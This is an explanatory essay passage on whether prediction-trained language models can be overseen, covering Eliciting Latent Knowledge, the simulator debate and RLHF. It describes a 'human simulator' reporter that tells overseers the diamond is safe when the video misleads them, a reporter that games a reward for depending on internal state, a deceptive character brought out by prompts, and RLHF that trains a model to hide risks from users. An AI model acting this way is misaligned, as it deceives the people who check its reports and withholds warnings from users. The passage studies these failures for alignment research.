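"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network in the system predicts what the camera will show next, given video of the room and a possible sequence of actions. A program then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the network must somehow represent the tampering, but people watching the video see only a diamond on its pedestal.

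The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter", a part that reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when they are not. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it lies inside the vault.
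- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that answer.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly. They differ only when the video misleads people, and then the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The predictor's code length for the video is the same with either reporter, so developers can't use it to tell which one they have.

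The code length of the training answers can even favour the simulator. Suppose people answered 10,000 questions and got 1% of them wrong because the video was misleading. The translator gives the true answers, so a code that allows for the error rate needs about 0.08 bits to encode each human answer, or roughly 808 bits in total. A perfect simulator would predict the mistakes too and need almost no bits. The MDL principle would then select the simulator unless its description was at least about 808 bits longer than the translator's.

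Rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state might rule out the simulator, but Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that could earn this reward without reporting what the predictor has worked out. It could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would therefore vary with the internal state.

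Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so their counterexamples do not show that ordinary training would produce a dishonest reporter. They find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening, but it is difficult to check whether a reporter has done so. In the experiments on belief states, researchers could judge a probe's accuracy because they had designed the source and knew its true state. When people cannot detect tampering, they have no known true state to check the reporter's answers against.

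### Prediction beyond human ability

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. This is an argument against a common belief, described in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, that a model trained on human writing can't become much more intelligent than the most intelligent people who wrote it.

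One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only has to choose two primes and multiply them, but the predictor has to factor the product. Predicting which mistake a speaker will make also takes knowledge that the speaker doesn't need. Scientific papers report results that nobody knew before the experiment. In all these cases, a predictor that had reached human ability would still lower its log loss by improving further.

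This argument about what training rewards is sound, but it does not show that a model will learn every ability that training rewards. The list of primes is an example. If the first prime is a random one with 100 digits, a model that cannot factor the product needs about 324 bits to encode that prime, while one that can needs hardly any. If a training set of a trillion tokens contains a million such lines, learning to factor would lower the average loss by only about 0.0003 bits per token. A network of limited size may never learn an ability that lowers the loss so little and takes so much computation.

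Yudkowsky went further and concluded that GPT's task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if such models came to think like people. A reviewer of the essay objected that there is also no limit to how well one can perform the task of being human, since more intelligent people can always do it better. The reviewer added that different tasks would lead to different ways of thinking, whether or not one task is harder. Both points seem right, but neither undermines the main argument.

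Sutskever argued in the 2023 interview that a predictor could surpass people in another way. One could ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and a good enough model of ordinary people might extrapolate to such a person even if none exists. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people. Code length doesn't help in judging this answer because it measures how well a model predicts text that people have written, and there is no such text from the imaginary person.

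### Predictors and the characters they produce

A language model can write like a doctor, a liar or a chess player, each of whom has aims. The pseudonymous writer janus argues that we should regard the model as a simulator, which can produce many characters without sharing their aims. Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* gives the example of predicting the text of a manuscript in Oxford. A person who had to do this as accurately as possible might phone the librarian, while GPT would just predict the text, although it could probably explain how to make the call.

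The simulator view fits the account of in-context learning as a Bayesian mixture in which each source is a kind of writer. Suppose one training document in 1,000 comes from a deceptive character. Before the model reads a new document, that character has a weight of 0.001. About 10 bits of evidence in the text make it as likely as all the others combined. The model's average code length depends mostly on the other 999 in every 1,000 documents, so it indicates little about how the deceptive character behaves or how easily a prompt brings it out.

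Yudkowsky rejects the word "simulator" as well as "imitator". Suppose someone says a few made-up words, and a very powerful predictor gives the correct next one a probability of 20%. He suggests that most of the work would be inferring exactly who is speaking and what they are thinking, and that producing the word would be easy by comparison. Similarly, an actress can predict and perform your errors without being as error-prone as you are.

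Yudkowsky and janus agree that the network should not be confused with the character it is producing. The same reviewer pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay shows only that the training task is prediction, and that the kind of system this produces is still debatable. This applies to the simulator view too, since a network could achieve a low log loss whether it keeps many characters separate or has some tendencies common to all of them.

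### Code length after further training

Alexander mentions the view that a pure simulator is nothing to worry about, but that one trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) might be. As Sutskever explained to Patel, RLHF uses people's judgements to train a reward function, which is then used to train the model. On the view Alexander mentions, RLHF can make the model consistently simulate one agent, which may have harmful goals.

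A simple case shows how much this can change while the base model's code length stays fixed. A common form of RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where β is a constant that limits how far the model moves. For a given prompt, the best result is

P_after(reply) ∝ P_base(reply) × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the base model is equally likely to warn a user about a risk or to hide it. If the reward for the warning is higher by 3β, the trained model gives the warning 95% of the time. If a developer reverses the rewards, the trained model hides the risk 95% of the time. Both trained models come from the same base model, so we can't tell from the base model's code length which of them we have.

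The KL divergence between each of the two models and the base model is only about 0.72 bits per reply, or less than 0.002 bits per token for a 500-token reply. A change that small would be hard to detect in a compression test, but it determines whether users receive the warning.

Further training can also change what a model can do. Sutskever said in 2023 that models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they couldn't write anything down, but quite good when they could "think out loud", and he expected special training to improve this. A compression test can miss an ability that depends on written working, because the model must normally assign probabilities to the next token of someone else's text straight away.

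Yudkowsky's reviewer remarked in 2024 that what a model trained only to predict human text could do had become an academic question, because developers were already using RLHF, machine-generated data and other methods.

### Pattern matching and danger

The compression results can also tempt people to the opposite conclusion from Sutskever's. If text-trained models compress photographs only by matching and continuing patterns, perhaps they do nothing else with text, and so pose little danger. This argument has three premises:

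1. Training rewards a model only for predicting the next token.
2. Such a model merely matches patterns.
3. A system that merely matches patterns cannot do anything dangerous.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander disputes the step from the first premise to the second. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. In the same way, training a network to predict tokens does not determine how it produces its predictions. For example, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude predicts where a line of text will break, it represents its position in the line as points along helical curves in a six-dimensional space. It then compares positions by rotating these curves, not by looking up which token usually follows another.

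The character-counting example shows that a network can use elaborate internal methods to predict a single token. It is weak evidence for Alexander's further suggestion that a model's thoughts probably look like a world model in the abstract. If the training objective does not determine the mechanism, it does not guarantee that the mechanism includes an understanding of the world. Alexander's objection therefore weakens both Sutskever's argument and the pattern-matching argument.

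Even if the second premise were true, the third would not follow, because finding and continuing patterns is itself a general capability. It allowed networks trained on meaningless data to predict text, images and speech, and it can apply to computer code or to how people respond to persuasion. A system can also cause harm without understanding what it harms, as a computer worm can shut down a hospital without representing hospitals or patients.

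We know what the models of 2026 can do from evidence other than compression, because people run the programs and check the proofs that the models write. Those programs and proofs are equally correct whether a model compresses photographs by representing what they show or by finding regularities in the first few rows.
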